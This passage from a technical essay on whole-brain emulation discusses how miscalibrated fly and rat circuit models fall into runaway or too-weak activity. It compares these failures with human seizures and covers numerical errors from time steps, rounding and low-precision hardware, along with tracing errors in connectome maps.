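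*Large-scale biophysically detailed model of somatosensory thalamocortical circuits in NetPyNE* (Borges, Moreira and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt the cortex model in different software, with simpler rules for which neurons connect. The rebuilt model also burst about once a second, and lowering calcium from 2.0 to 1.2 mM again made the firing irregular. The replication is only partly independent because it reused the original neuron models and synapse data. It also compared only two calcium levels, so it doesn't show where the transition lies.

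Leaving out cell types may have a similar effect to raising calcium. A much reduced version of the circuit in *Multimodal Modeling of Neural Network Activity* fired synchronously. Its builders suggest that a wider variety of cells could have prevented this by adding inhibition, but they did not test the idea. Coarse time steps can also synchronise a model, for purely numerical reasons.

The rat model is evidence that a small change in one shared setting can move a whole circuit into a different kind of activity. Its slow synchronous waves don't mean that it had epilepsy, because healthy cortex also produces them in deep sleep.

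### Runaway activity in fly models

Fly models built in late 2026 simulated smell inaccurately. In a fly, smell receptors excite projection neurons in a region called the antennal lobe, and these pass the signal to the Kenyon cells, which help the fly learn about odours. Local neurons connect the projection neurons to one another. In a real fly, an odour activates 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells. In the October 2026 model described in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, both main test odours activated 68% of them, in nearly the same pattern.

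When the model started from silence, no Kenyon cells fired. But once the smell receptors had fired at just five spikes a second, about two thirds of the Kenyon cells became active and stayed active after the input stopped.

Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, had the same problem in November with a network of 155,858 neurons from the same fly. Odour input set off self-sustained activity in about 7,900 of them until he made two edits. The first removed 354,359 chemical synapses, less than 1% of the total, that excitatory local neurons make within the antennal lobe. The second corrected APL, a neuron that inhibits Kenyon cells to keep their activity sparse. The model's default rule had made APL excitatory because the data contained no prediction of its neurotransmitter.

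The first edit was needed because the scan does not show gap junctions. In real flies, the excitatory local neurons act on projection neurons largely through these electrical links. The current through a gap junction depends on the difference in voltage between the two cells:

$$I = g(V_1 - V_2)$$

Here *g* is the conductance of the junction. One cell gains only the current that the other loses, and the flow stops when their voltages are equal. A chemical synapse has no such limit, because each spike drives new current into the receiving neuron without taking any from the sender. The scan shows that the same local neurons also have chemical synapses, and the models treated every one as full-strength excitation. Since projection neurons excite the local neurons in return, this created a loop that could sustain itself.

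The October modellers broke the loop by reducing the output of these local neurons to 15% of its original strength, which lowered the share of active Kenyon cells to 6%. Neither model contains the antennal lobe's gap junctions, so the explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by adding them. In *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, Asis (2026) found that the antennal lobe merged all odours into one response in a model of a different fly, so the problem does not seem to be specific to one scan.

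The cause would have been hard to find by testing one part at a time. When the October modellers silenced the 11 types of excitatory local neuron separately, only one type made much difference, lowering the share of active Kenyon cells from 68% to 50%. If the individual effects had simply added up, silencing all 11 types together would have left 40% of the cells active, but it left only 3%. When only one type was silenced, the others could keep most of the activity going.

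Someone watching the simulated fly could also easily have missed the fault, because the fly still reached 95% of the odour sources in its test arenas while its Kenyon cells were constantly active. When Muñoz Arias rebuilt the experiment, he found that a hand-written rule steered the fly, using only a single number from the network.

The abnormal activity did, however, disrupt learning. When the October modellers gave the fly a punishment signal with no odour present, it later avoided the odour anyway, because its Kenyon cells were firing constantly and so their synapses changed. None of 20 simulated flies reached the odour source afterwards. With the loop weakened, all 20 reached it after the same treatment. By analogy, a human emulation with constant abnormal activity might behave normally for a while but form false associations.

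Overall synaptic strength also matters. Asis attributed some stray responses to whole-brain bursts that occurred at 0.37 to 0.39 mV per synapse, roughly 35 to 42% above the usual 0.275 mV. A safe value for one map may be too high for another. Muñoz Arias used 0.275 mV for the female fly but had to reduce it to 0.18 mV for a male, whose map contains about three times as many synapses.

Some brains may owe part of their stability to mechanisms that these models omit. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain*, estimated the connections among 20,089 fly neurons from their shapes. They could easily stabilise the network by adding short-term depression, in which a synapse weakens briefly after heavy use. When they shuffled the connections, the network showed seizure-like firing despite the short-term depression,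 so its stabilising effect depended on the wiring. In the rat cortex model of Borges and colleagues, however, the synchronous bursts appeared only after they added short-term changes in synaptic strength. Short-term depression that acts late can produce a cycle in which neurons fire together, their synapses weaken and recover, and the neurons fire together again.

### How human seizures start and stop

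Most human seizures end by themselves within a few minutes, whereas the activity in the October fly model continued indefinitely. The Epileptor, a mathematical model that Viktor Jirsa and colleagues published in 2014, suggests why. It has four variables that change quickly, which produce the electrical discharges of a seizure, and a fifth, *z*, that changes slowly:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \frac{4(x - x_0) - z}{\tau}$$

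Here *x* is one of the fast variables, $x_0$ sets how prone the tissue is to seizures, and $\tau$ is a large number that makes *z* change slowly. *z* stands for gradual changes in the tissue, such as shifts in ion concentrations and energy supply. Over a certain range of *z*, the tissue can either rest or discharge, depending on what it was doing before. In seizure-prone tissue, *z* falls during rest until the resting state is no longer possible, and a seizure begins abruptly. The seizure raises *x* on average, which makes *z* climb until the discharges can't continue. The discharges slow down towards the end, as they do in many patients.

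The fly network has comparable quiet and active states, and a little input moves it from quiet to active. It has no slow variable to move it back. If the comparison extends to humans, an emulation that includes fast signalling but not metabolism or changing ion concentrations could start a seizure and be unable to end it.

Status epilepticus is a seizure that fails to stop. Doctors begin emergency treatment once a convulsive seizure has lasted five minutes, and the risk of lasting harm rises after about 30. The seizure also gets harder to stop with time, partly because neurons withdraw the receptors that the standard drugs act on. In non-convulsive status epilepticus, a person may only seem confused or unresponsive, and doctors need a recording of the brain's electrical activity to confirm the diagnosis. An emulation without a body could not convulse, so its seizures might also look like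 confusion or unresponsiveness.

Neurologists also distinguish focal seizures, which begin in one hemisphere and may spread, from generalised seizures, which involve both hemispheres from the start. Human evidence suggests that the type of seizure depends only loosely on whether a construction error is local, such as a badly scanned region, or affects every cell. People with Dravet syndrome, for example, have a faulty gene throughout the brain but can have both focal and generalised seizures.

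### What patients say seizures feel like

Patients stay fully aware during some focal seizures and can describe them. They may feel a sensation rising from the stomach, smell something that isn't there, or feel intensely that they have lived through the moment before. The experience depends largely on where the abnormal activity is. Seizures in the visual cortex may cause flashes or coloured shapes, while those around the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, can cause fear.

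Ictal fear, which is fear that is part of a seizure, comes on suddenly and for no reason the patient can find. It ranges from unease to terror or a conviction that death is near. It usually lasts from seconds to a couple of minutes, and doctors can mistake it for a panic attack. A few patients instead feel bliss or complete clarity. Surgeons have produced fear in awake patients by electrically stimulating the amygdala, so the abnormal activity in a seizure can cause fear directly, and the fear isn't simply a reaction to having the seizure.

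Other seizures reduce awareness or cause its loss. During an absence seizure, a generalised type common in children, the person stops and stares for several seconds, then carries on, often without knowing that anything happened. In a tonic-clonic seizure, the person loses consciousness, stiffens and jerks, and wakes confused and exhausted. Some focal seizures also impair awareness, and the person may fumble with clothing or smack their lips while unable to respond. Patients therefore cannot reliably report their own seizures. In 2007, Christian Hoppe and colleagues compared patients' counts with video recordings and found that the patients had missed more than half of their seizures.

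A seizure can stop the brain from storing memories, so someone who remembers nothing might still have had experiences during the seizure, such as fear.

These reports suggest by analogy that, if an emulation can have experiences, the amount of abnormal activity would be a poor guide to how much it suffers. A seizure confined to the emulated amygdala might be terrifying yet involve so few neurons that an alarm measuring only total firing could miss it, while a seizure across the whole brain might involve no experience.

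### Can the emulation correct itself?

Homeostatic plasticity gives living neurons some protection against miscalibration. In one form, called synaptic scaling, a neuron that fires too much weakens all its excitatory inputs by the same proportion, and one that fires too little strengthens them. A simple rule for each weight *w* is

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{w\,(r_{\text{target}} - r)}{k}$$

where *r* is the neuron's firing rate, $r_{\text{target}}$ is the rate it aims for, and *k* sets how slowly the weight changes. Because the rule multiplies every weight by the same factor, it preserves their relative strengths, which may store memories.

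In *Firing rate homeostasis counteracts changes in stability of recurrent neural networks*, Bachmann, Tetzlaff and colleagues (2020) tested a version of this remedy while studying Alzheimer's disease, in which people lose synapses. They removed connections between excitatory neurons from a simulated network, which lowered its firing rate and made it less sensitive to small disturbances. They then strengthened the remaining connections until the average firing rate was back to normal. This also restored the sensitivity, the irregular timing of the spikes and the degree of synchrony, because the firing rate almost completely determines how stable the activity is in this network, as their mathematical analysis showed. An emulation that regulated its firing rate might therefore correct its stability too, without anyone having to find the original error.

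This remedy has limits. In ageing and dementia, synapses grow by only about 9 to 24%. When Bachmann and colleagues capped the increase at 20%, the network recovered only up to a certain amount of synapse loss. If total excitation must stay constant, a 20% increase can make up for a loss of about 17%. Some scans miss far more connections than that, as the scan used for the October fly model did among the outputs of its Kenyon cells. Scaling also can't restore whatever information the missing connections held.

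Synaptic scaling can also be too slow to prevent a seizure, because it takes hours to days in living tissue and a seizure can begin in seconds. Engineers could speed up scaling in an emulation, but a correction that is too fast can overshoot, making the network swing between too much activity and too little.

Homeostatic plasticity can even cause the problem it is meant to prevent. Suppose an emulation with *m* = 0.95 first runs without a body and receives only a tenth of its normal input. Its steady activity, *h*/(1 − *m*), also falls to a tenth of its normal level. Homeostatic plasticity then restores the firing rate by strengthening synapses until *m* reaches 0.995. When the builders connect the body and the input returns to normal, activity rises to ten times the intended level, and a further increase of about 0.5% in synaptic strength would make it grow without limit. This is consistent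 with the result of Bachmann and colleagues, who kept the outside input constant. Something similar may happen in people. One theory of epilepsy after a head injury holds that neurons cut off from their usual inputs become too excitable as homeostatic plasticity restores their activity.

### Too little activity

An emulation could also be too quiet. In the first example, synapses that were 20% too weak cut the average cascade from 20 spikes to about four. Signals would fade before travelling far, and the network would have difficulty retaining information for more than a moment. The emulation might be slow, forgetful or unresponsive, and testers could mistake this for calm. Alzheimer's disease is a possible parallel, since synapse loss correlates closely with the severity of patients' cognitive problems.

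Low activity can also make a model do the wrong thing. In real flies, the DNa02 neuron on each side of the body turns the animal towards that side by shortening the steps of the legs there. The October fly model had no ongoing activity in its leg circuits when its senses were off, so DNa02 had nothing to reduce. Stimulating it increased leg activity instead, and the simulated fly turned the wrong way. With the smell receptors active, stimulating the right DNa02 made the fly turn the correct way, but stimulating the left one did not.

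No single level of added random background activity worked for every function. When every neuron received two random input spikes a second, the steering neurons began to suppress leg activity, as they do in real flies, but the feeding response to sugar became too weak to pass its test. At 20 a second, the escape response also failed, while a grooming command still worked.

Attempts to stop runaway activity can also suppress activity too much. To separate the merged odours, Asis made 44 excitatory local neurons inhibitory, but then only 0.7% of the Kenyon cells responded, too few to tell odours apart. He compensated by making the synapses onto the Kenyon cells eight times stronger. When he made them only six times stronger, training had about half as much effect on the punished odour. The model then worked, but the two changes balanced each other, so altering either one alone could disrupt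 it again.

### Where the comparison with epilepsy breaks down

A prolonged seizure can kill overexcited neurons and stop a person's breathing, and the person may fall or drown. An emulation has no tissue to damage, and unless its builders simulate cell death, its neurons will survive any amount of firing. Engineers can also stop the run at once and go back to a state saved before the seizure.

Stopping the run does not undo anything the emulation has already felt. Although an emulation has no tissue to injure, a seizure may still leave a trace if the emulation can learn, because abnormal activity may alter its synapses, as it did in the October fly model. Engineers would also have to notice the seizure quickly, because an emulation running 100 times faster than a living brain would go through ten minutes of seizure in six seconds.

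## Can rounding and time steps make an emulated brain ill?

Even with a perfect scan and correct parameters, an emulation would contain errors, because a computer can only solve its equations approximately. Some of these errors affect only the timing of individual neurons' firing. These are probably harmless because, as Sandberg and Bostrom noted, the brain's own noise also shifts this timing. Others change lasting features of the activity, such as its rhythm or how many neurons fire together, and could plausibly cause symptoms.

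Weather and climate differ in a similar way. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a simple weather model from numbers rounded to three decimal places instead of six, and the new forecast soon looked nothing like the old one. Rounding had changed the weather on particular days, but gave no reason to expect hotter summers. By contrast, a model that slightly overestimates how much sunlight the ground absorbs will get the summers wrong as well. Epilepsy and depression are more like climate, because they show in how a brain behaves over weeks or years.

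### How a computer advances the model

A neuron's voltage changes continuously, but a computer usually calculates it only once per time step. The simplest method, forward Euler, works out how fast the voltage is changing and assumes that this rate holds until the next step. For the fly model of Shiu and colleagues, with a time step of Δt, this gives

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \Delta t\,\frac{g - (v - V_{\text{rest}})}{T_{\text{mbr}}}$$

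The computer does this for every neuron and then checks which ones have passed the threshold and should fire.

The rate of change doesn't stay constant during a step, so the new voltage is slightly wrong. Without input, a voltage's distance from rest in the fly model should fall to 36.79% of its starting value after 20 ms. Forward Euler gives 35.85% with steps of 1 ms and 36.70% with steps of 0.1 ms, so a step ten times smaller makes the error about ten times smaller.

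The computer also rounds the times of spikes. In NEST, a widely used simulator, most models record a spike at the end of the time step in which the voltage crossed the threshold, as NEST's *Scheduling and simulation flow* explains. If the voltage rises above the threshold and falls back within one step, the model misses the spike. Such losses can be rare with a method that Hanuschkin and colleagues published in 2010, which calculates when within a step each spike occurred. According to NEST's *Questions and answers about precise neurons*, this method misses at most five spikes a second, or one in 20,000, in a network of 10,000 neurons that each fire about ten times a second.

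An ordinary 64-bit number holds only about 16 digits, so the computer rounds after every operation. The order of operations can therefore affect the result. On most computers, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6.

### Errors that change only the exact spikes

Differences this small can eventually change every spike in a network. Pauli, Weidel and colleagues (2018), in *Reproducing Polychronization*, tried to reproduce Eugene Izhikevich's original 1,000-neuron network in NEST. After they matched the main features of the two versions, the networks could produce identical spikes for several simulated hours and then diverge completely. To remove the last differences, they had to make both versions do the arithmetic in the same order, for example by replacing 0.04*v*² + 5*v* with (0.04*v* + 5)*v*, which is algebraically the same.

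Living cortex also amplifies small disturbances. London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, estimated that one extra spike in a rat's cortex causes about 28 more in the neurons that receive it. They injected tiny currents into 40 neurons and found that each picocoulomb of charge raised the chance of an extra spike by 0.061. A typical excitatory input delivers 0.31 picocoulombs, and a neuron has about 1,500 targets:

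$$0.061 \times 0.31 \times 1{,}500 \approx 28$$

Five rounds of this growth would produce about 17 million extra spikes, but extra spikes also reach inhibitory neurons, which limit the growth by stopping other neurons from firing. This inhibition probably also explains why the branching ratios in the previous section were below 1. Those ratios describe total activity, in which prevented spikes offset extra ones.

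London and colleagues checked the estimate by triggering single spikes in ten neurons while recording from others nearby. The estimate implied a rise of 0.04 to 0.08 spikes a second in the neighbours' firing rates, and the measured rise was 0.03 to 0.065. The rats were under anaesthesia, but *Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex* reports that spikes added to a single neuron also have widespread effects in awake mice.

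The rat cortex model of the Blue Brain Project is just as sensitive. When Nolte and colleagues removed all randomness from it and added one spike, the activity soon took a completely different course. A current so weak that it moved most spikes by less than 0.05 ms eventually had the same effect. With the model's normal randomness switched on, two runs from an identical starting point were more than half as different as unrelated runs within 20 ms. Most of that randomness came from synapses, which often fail to release any neurotransmitter when a spike arrives.

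Rounding adds very little to the brain's own noise. At 64 bits, it changes a voltage of −65 mV by around a hundred-trillionth of a millivolt, whereas London and colleagues put the cortex's own voltage fluctuations at 2.2 to 4.5 mV. Two runs of an emulation with realistically noisy synapses would diverge within a fraction of a second, however precise the arithmetic.

One objection is that the brain may need precise spike times. London and colleagues doubt that the cortex relies on them much, because the sudden voltage jumps needed to time a spike to within a millisecond occurred only about once every three hours per neuron. But Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, found that when mice felt an object with their whiskers, over 70% of the spikes they recorded came in millisecond-scale periods after a touch. Both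 results may be right for different kinds of activity. In the model of Nolte and colleagues, sensory input made some neurons fire at almost the same millisecond in every run, even though the network was chaotic. Such input would keep overriding tiny rounding errors, but it would not protect against a time step of 1 ms, which is too coarse to represent this timing properly.

A rounding error could also determine whether a seizure starts at a particular time. If rounding errors are as likely to prevent a seizure as to cause one, the emulation's overall seizure risk stays the same.

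### Errors that change the statistics

Suppose one neuron reaches threshold at 3.1 ms and another at 3.9 ms. With a time step of 1 ms, both fire at 4 ms, and any neuron they both connect to receives the two inputs together. The inputs are then more likely to make that neuron fire than they would be separately, and its spike is also delayed to a whole time step. *On Numerical Simulations of Integrate-and-Fire Neural Networks* (Hansel, Mato and colleagues, 1998) demonstrated this artificial synchrony in a small network of excitatory neurons.

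NEST's *Artificial synchrony in discrete-time simulations* recreates that network with 128 neurons, all connected to one another, and measures synchrony as

$$\Sigma = \frac{\text{variance of the average voltage}}{\text{average variance of the individual voltages}}$$

Σ is 1 if all the neurons fluctuate together, and 1/128 if they are independent and equally variable, because their fluctuations then mostly cancel in the average. Smaller steps reduce the false synchrony. Morrison, Straube and colleagues (2007), in *Exact Subthreshold Integration with Continuous Spike Times in Discrete-Time Neural Network Simulations*, avoided it by calculating when each spike occurred within its step and passing that time on to the receiving neurons.

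Izhikevich's program used steps of 1 ms, and its voltages often reached about 1,000 mV, far beyond those of a real neuron. Pauli and colleagues separated the effects of inaccurate voltages from those of rounded spike times. They first calculated the voltages in steps of 0.1 ms but still allowed spikes only once per millisecond. Then they used 0.1 ms steps for the spikes and transmission delays too. They adjusted the synaptic weights so that a spike had a similar effect on a neuron in each version.

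| | Original program | Finer voltages, 1 ms spike grid | Finer voltages, 0.1 ms spike grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average firing rate (spikes a second) | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.84 |
| Strongest rhythm | about 40 Hz | about 27 Hz | about 25 Hz |
| Fano factor, 1 ms bins | 2.21 | 2.29 | 1.89 |
| Fano factor, 0.5 ms bins | 12.20 | 12.34 | 2.91 |
| Groups wired to fire in a set sequence | 4,300 | 13,000 | 151 |

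The Fano factor is the variance of the number of spikes per bin divided by its mean, and it rises when neurons fire together. The contrast in the 0.5 ms bins is partly due to the measurement, because a 1 ms grid leaves every second bin empty. Even so, inaccurate voltages had produced the 40 Hz rhythm, and the coarse grid accounted for nearly all the groups. Izhikevich had linked the groups to attention and consciousness, and the rhythm to cognitive tasks, so researchers could mistake a numerical error for a sign of healthy thought.

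An alarm based on average firing rates might have missed all this, because those rates differed by less than 20%. The effect of such a fault on a person is hard to predict. People with schizophrenia often have abnormal rhythms in this frequency range, but the comparison is only an analogy, and researchers don't know to what extent the rhythms cause the symptoms.

A time step can also change how strongly neurons affect one another. *Critical synchronization and 1/f noise in inhibitory/excitatory rich-club neural networks* (Aguilar-Velázquez and Guzmán-Vargas, 2019) simulated a network of 625 neurons. With steps of 0.1 ms, a synaptic weight of about 40 mV gave an average of five spikes a second. Larger steps needed smaller weights, because each incoming spike delivered current for one step, however long that was. By the same scaling, steps of 1 ms would need only about 4 mV. If someone set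 the weights at 0.1 ms and then switched to 1 ms to save money, every input would become ten times stronger. This is an extreme but avoidable case of a shared error. In the fly model, an input fades over 5 ms whatever the step, so changing the step has no such effect.

Time steps that suit simple neurons may be much too long for detailed ones. *Simulation of Large Scale Neural Models With Event-Driven Connectivity Generation* describes simulated neurons from the striatum with realistic ion channels. Their spikes had the wrong shape with a time step of 0.05 ms and began to look right at 0.03 ms, and the simulations used 0.005 ms. An emulation with that much detail might need 20 times as many steps as one with simple neurons at 0.1 ms.

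### Low-precision hardware

Neuromorphic chips, which are designed to run networks of spiking neurons, often save time and energy by storing numbers with fewer digits. This need not do much harm. In *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker and the Neural Network*, van Albada, Rowley and colleagues (2018) ran a model of a square millimetre of cortex, with 77,169 neurons, on SpiNNaker and in the simulation software NEST. SpiNNaker uses fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point. With time steps of 0.1 ms, both systems came similarly close to a more precise simulation in firing rates, spike irregularity and correlations between neurons.

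SpiNNaker had to run about 20 times slower than a living brain to do this. It runs in real time only with steps of 1 ms, the size that distorted Izhikevich's network. Anyone who wants to talk to an emulation at normal speed would therefore be tempted to use steps that are too long.

Low precision made some neurons fire faster than they should when Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, ran the fly model on Intel's Loihi 2 chips. The connections in the model range from 2,405 inhibitory synapses to 1,897 excitatory ones. Wang and colleagues stored each as a 9-bit number and cut anything outside the range from −256 to 255 down to those limits. This affected only 1,091 connections, or 0.007% of the total. The neurons that fired too fast had presumably lost inhibition, since the strongest inhibitory connection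 kept only about a tenth of its strength.

Spreading the 512 values evenly over the full range would have damaged the weakest connections instead. Neighbouring values would be more than eight synapses apart, so every connection of four synapses or fewer would round to zero, and a large share of the fly's connections consist of a single synapse. Chip designers could use more bits or space the values unevenly, but they couldn't tell from the average error per connection whether they had damaged something important.

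The chips simulated a second of fly activity in 54 ms with time steps of 0.1 ms, and in 12 ms with steps of 1 ms. Firing rates mostly matched the original model, except in the neurons affected by the capped weights and some that fired too slowly because of a simplified input. The test was easy, though, because only about 0.3% of the neurons were active, each run lasted one simulated second, and synaptic strengths were fixed.

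### Errors that learning can accumulate

A person's emulation would have to learn, and a small bias in updating its synaptic weights could then build up. If a computer updates a weight *n* times with an error of size ε each time, independent errors mostly cancel, as they do across synapses, and typically add up to only ε√*n*, while a constant bias adds up to ε*n*. With one update a second and an error of a millionth of a millivolt, random errors would come to about 0.006 mV after a year. A constant bias would come to about 32 mV, more than three times the maximum synaptic weight of 10 mV in Izhikevich's network. A learning rule that keeps weights within bounds might stop the drift much earlier, but random noise in the brain would not reliably cancel it.

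Low precision can also prevent learning. An 8-bit number can divide a range from 0 to 10 mV into steps of about 0.04 mV. If an experience should strengthen a synapse by 0.01 mV, rounding to the nearest step erases the change, however often the experience recurs. The emulation might resemble a patient who remembers the distant past but cannot form new memories. Engineers can avoid this by rounding up or down at random, so that the synapse strengthens by a full step about one time in four. The average change is then correct, although individual changes are noisy.

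Time steps can also bias learning that depends on the order of spikes. In Izhikevich's network, a synapse gets stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires just after. Coarse steps make more pairs of spikes exactly simultaneous, so the program needs a rule for ties. In their first attempt, Pauli and colleagues used a different rule from Izhikevich's, and their spikes also arrived 1 ms later. Together with two other differences in the learning rule, these changes left five sequence groups in ten runs, compared with thousands in a single run of Izhikevich's program.

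Pauli and colleagues' later results are more worrying, because the two versions they compared looked equivalent. One reproduced Izhikevich's program spike for spike. The other kept the same neurons, learning rule and 1 ms step, but used more standard arithmetic for the synapses and generated its own random numbers. They ran each version 100 times, for five simulated hours each time. The exact copy settled into a rhythm of about 60 Hz in 87 runs and about 40 Hz in the other 13. The other version settled at about 60 Hz in only 14 runs and about 40 Hz in 86. Networks with different rhythms also had different patterns of synaptic weights. Pauli and colleagues did not find out which difference between the versions was responsible.

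This complicates the claim that changes to exact spikes are harmless. Within each version, the random numbers alone determined which lasting state the network reached, so a rounding error could presumably do the same. If a person's brain could also end up healthy or ill by chance, an emulation with good arithmetic would run the same risk as the person. If the arithmetic changed the odds, as something did between these two versions, that would be a construction error. An adult brain may be harder to push into a different lasting state than this network, which started with identical excitatory weights and had to develop its structure.

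### How to check for numerical errors

Builders can look for harmful numerical errors by running the emulation again with smaller time steps and more digits of precision. The exact spikes will differ between the runs. If the relevant measures of activity stay the same, NEST's developers see no general reason to treat the more precise run of a chaotic network as more correct. If the firing rates, synchrony, rhythms or learned weights change, the original settings were too coarse.

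It helps to change the time step and the number of digits separately, while keeping delays and the total effect of each spike fixed. With a method like forward Euler, halving the step should roughly halve the error once the steps are small enough. If a rhythm moves from 40 to 32 Hz and then to 28 Hz as the step halves twice, it is probably converging to about 24 Hz.

Each setting needs many runs, because chance alone can produce different results. Ten runs would probably have been enough to notice a change as large as the one from 87% to 14%. But if coarse arithmetic raised the risk of a bad outcome from 13% to 20%, builders would need more than 400 runs at each setting for an 80% chance of detecting it. The runs must also last long enough for learning to matter, and smaller steps make them require more computation. For a human emulation, builders would probably have to do most of this testing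 on smaller circuits, where they could miss errors that appear only in the whole brain.

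## What would mistakes in the wiring map do?

Mistakes in a wiring map would mostly cut long connections. An emulation built from a poor map might therefore resemble a patient whose brain regions still work but can't exchange signals properly. Other mistakes would add connections that the original brain never had, and strokes have no comparable effect.

### How tracing goes wrong

In the images, thin branches from many cells lie packed together. Tracing software can lose a branch between one image and the next, which cuts one neuron in two (a split error), or treat two touching branches as one, which joins two neurons (a merge error). A separate program detects synapses, and it can miss real ones, report false ones or assign them to the wrong cell.

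*Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* explains that proofreaders clean a neuron by removing pieces that belong to other cells, and extend it by adding back pieces that the software left out. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* describes a program that automates some of this work. It detects suspicious shapes, such as a branch that suddenly changes width or an axon that doubles back towards the cell body, and removes everything beyond the suspect point. The removed piece returns to the pool of unattached fragments, so fixing a merge error leaves a split error unless somebody attaches the piece to the right cell.

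Developers can also choose which mistake their software makes more often. *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* describes software for tracing fly neurons that was set to tolerate some merges, because rejoining split neurons took up most of the proofreaders' effort. *An anatomical substrate of credit assignment in reinforcement learning* instead describes songbird software that first cut neurons into too many pieces, which avoided nearly all merges, and then joined the pieces.

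Proofreaders do not correct every error in a wiring map. In the male fly map, they looked at a loose fragment only if it had enough synapses. A program described in *Autoproof* (2025) later attached 200,000 of the remaining fragments, work that would have taken a person about four years. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* reports that the researchers accepted these joins at an estimated error rate of about 3%, so around 6,000 of them may be wrong.

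### Error rates and costs

The best error figures come from the female fly map used in the October fly model. For *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026) had experts mark every synapse in 16 small blocks of tissue without seeing the software's results. The software had found 78% of the real synaptic links, and 87% of the links it reported were real.

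The gap is much larger than these averages in the Kenyon cells mentioned earlier, where the map shows 36.6 outgoing links per cell instead of about 200. The software finds a synapse by recognising its receiving side, which is less distinct at some kinds of synapse. A newer version, trained on more examples from this fly, finds 259 million links in the same images instead of 218 million, so at least some missed synapses are recoverable.

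Bates and colleagues advise users to filter out autapses, connections from a neuron onto itself, which make up 2.1% of the detected links. They expect that in most cases the software correctly found the receiving side of a synapse but wrongly assigned the sending side to the same neuron. Filtering removes the false link, but the connection from the real sender is still missing.

*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* kept autapses, the false links from a neuron to itself, in its model. It explains that they had no effect because a neuron's signal to itself arrived 1.8 ms after its spike, within the 2.2 ms refractory period when the neuron ignores input. If the delay had been longer than 2.2 ms, the false links would have affected the neurons.

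Proofreading is much more expensive for mammalian brains. The fly total below comes from Bates and colleagues, the human time from Zanichelli and colleagues, and the other figures from Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*.

| | Fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading time per neuron | 20–30 minutes | 40 hours or more | over 3.5 hours, in a thin slab |
| Cost per neuron | about $100 for the whole process | about $1,000 for proofreading alone | must fall to $0.01 for a $1 billion project |
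| Whole brain | 38.6 person-years of proofreading, including the nerve cord | $7–21 billion for proofreading, by a 2023 estimate | about $100 billion in total, if proofreading is basically automatic |

The estimates for the mouse don't agree, since $1,000 for each of 70 million neurons would come to $70 billion. The human neurons took less time than the mouse neurons presumably because the slab was only 170 micrometres thick, so most of each long axon lay outside it.

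Software also left many errors in the mouse map. Tracing about 1,500 neurons thoroughly took more than a million manual corrections, according to Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025) in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*. That is roughly 700 per neuron, although some of the corrections were to other cells. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* reports that some cells are still traced more completely than others.

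Better software is reducing the proofreading work. Schons reports that Google's PATHFINDER cuts human proofreading about 80-fold, and Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026), in *ConnectomeBench2*, released 716,485 expert decisions from fly, zebrafish, mouse and human tissue for training similar tools. But even if proofreading each neuron took half an hour instead of 40 hours, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take more than 20 million person-years. People could check only a tiny sample of a human map, and the emulation would contain whatever errors the software left.

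### Why long axons suffer most

A long axon gives the software more chances to make a mistake, and one split is enough to cut off everything beyond it. If splits occur at random, at an average rate of λ per millimetre, the chance that an axon of length *L* has none is

$$P = e^{-\lambda L}$$

Suppose that one uncorrected split remains per 100 mm of axon:

| Axon length | Intact with one split per 100 mm | Intact with one split per 800 mm |
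|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 95% | 99% |
| 20 mm | 82% | 98% |
| 100 mm | 37% | 88% |
| 200 mm | 14% | 78% |

Almost all connections within a region would survive, but regions 100 mm apart would lose nearly two thirds of the axons between them. To keep 99% of those 100 mm axons intact, the software could leave only one split in about ten metres of axon.

The formula unrealistically assumes the same risk everywhere. *Connectomic reconstruction from hippocampal CA3 reveals spatially graded mossy fiber inputs* notes that the axons of pyramidal cells, a common type of excitatory neuron, are thinner than their dendrites (the branches that receive input) and more prone to tracing errors. But many long human axons have a thick coat of myelin, a fatty insulation that may make them easier to follow.

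Lost sections are another danger because they often cause split errors (*ConnectomeBench*, 2025). Bates and colleagues lost ten of their 7,010 sections completely, and four neighbouring sections have no images of the brain. If technicians cut a human brain equally thinly and lost sections at the same rate, a 100 mm axon running straight through the stack would cross more than 3,000 gaps. The software would have to bridge all but one of those gaps correctly to leave only one split in the axon.

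Payne and colleagues tested a possible remedy, using viruses to give each neuron in a patch of mouse brain a random combination of up to 18 proteins that acts as a barcode. Software could then match pieces of the same cell across a gap, and it could trace eight times as far without an error. The right-hand column of the table shows what the same improvement would do for long axons. But the living brain has to make the proteins, so the method couldn't help someone whose brain was preserved without them.

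Because each section is so thin, losing one would mainly cut the branches passing through it. Losing a thick slice would also destroy cell bodies and synapses, and the effect would be more like that of a stroke or a surgical wound.

### What disconnection does to patients

In 1965 the neurologist Norman Geschwind argued that many neurological syndromes come from broken connections between brain regions that still work. One of his examples was pure alexia, in which a person can write but can't read, even what they have just written. The damage typically destroys the left visual cortex and part of the corpus callosum, the bundle of axons that joins the two hemispheres. The right visual cortex still processes the words, but its output can't reach the language areas on the left.

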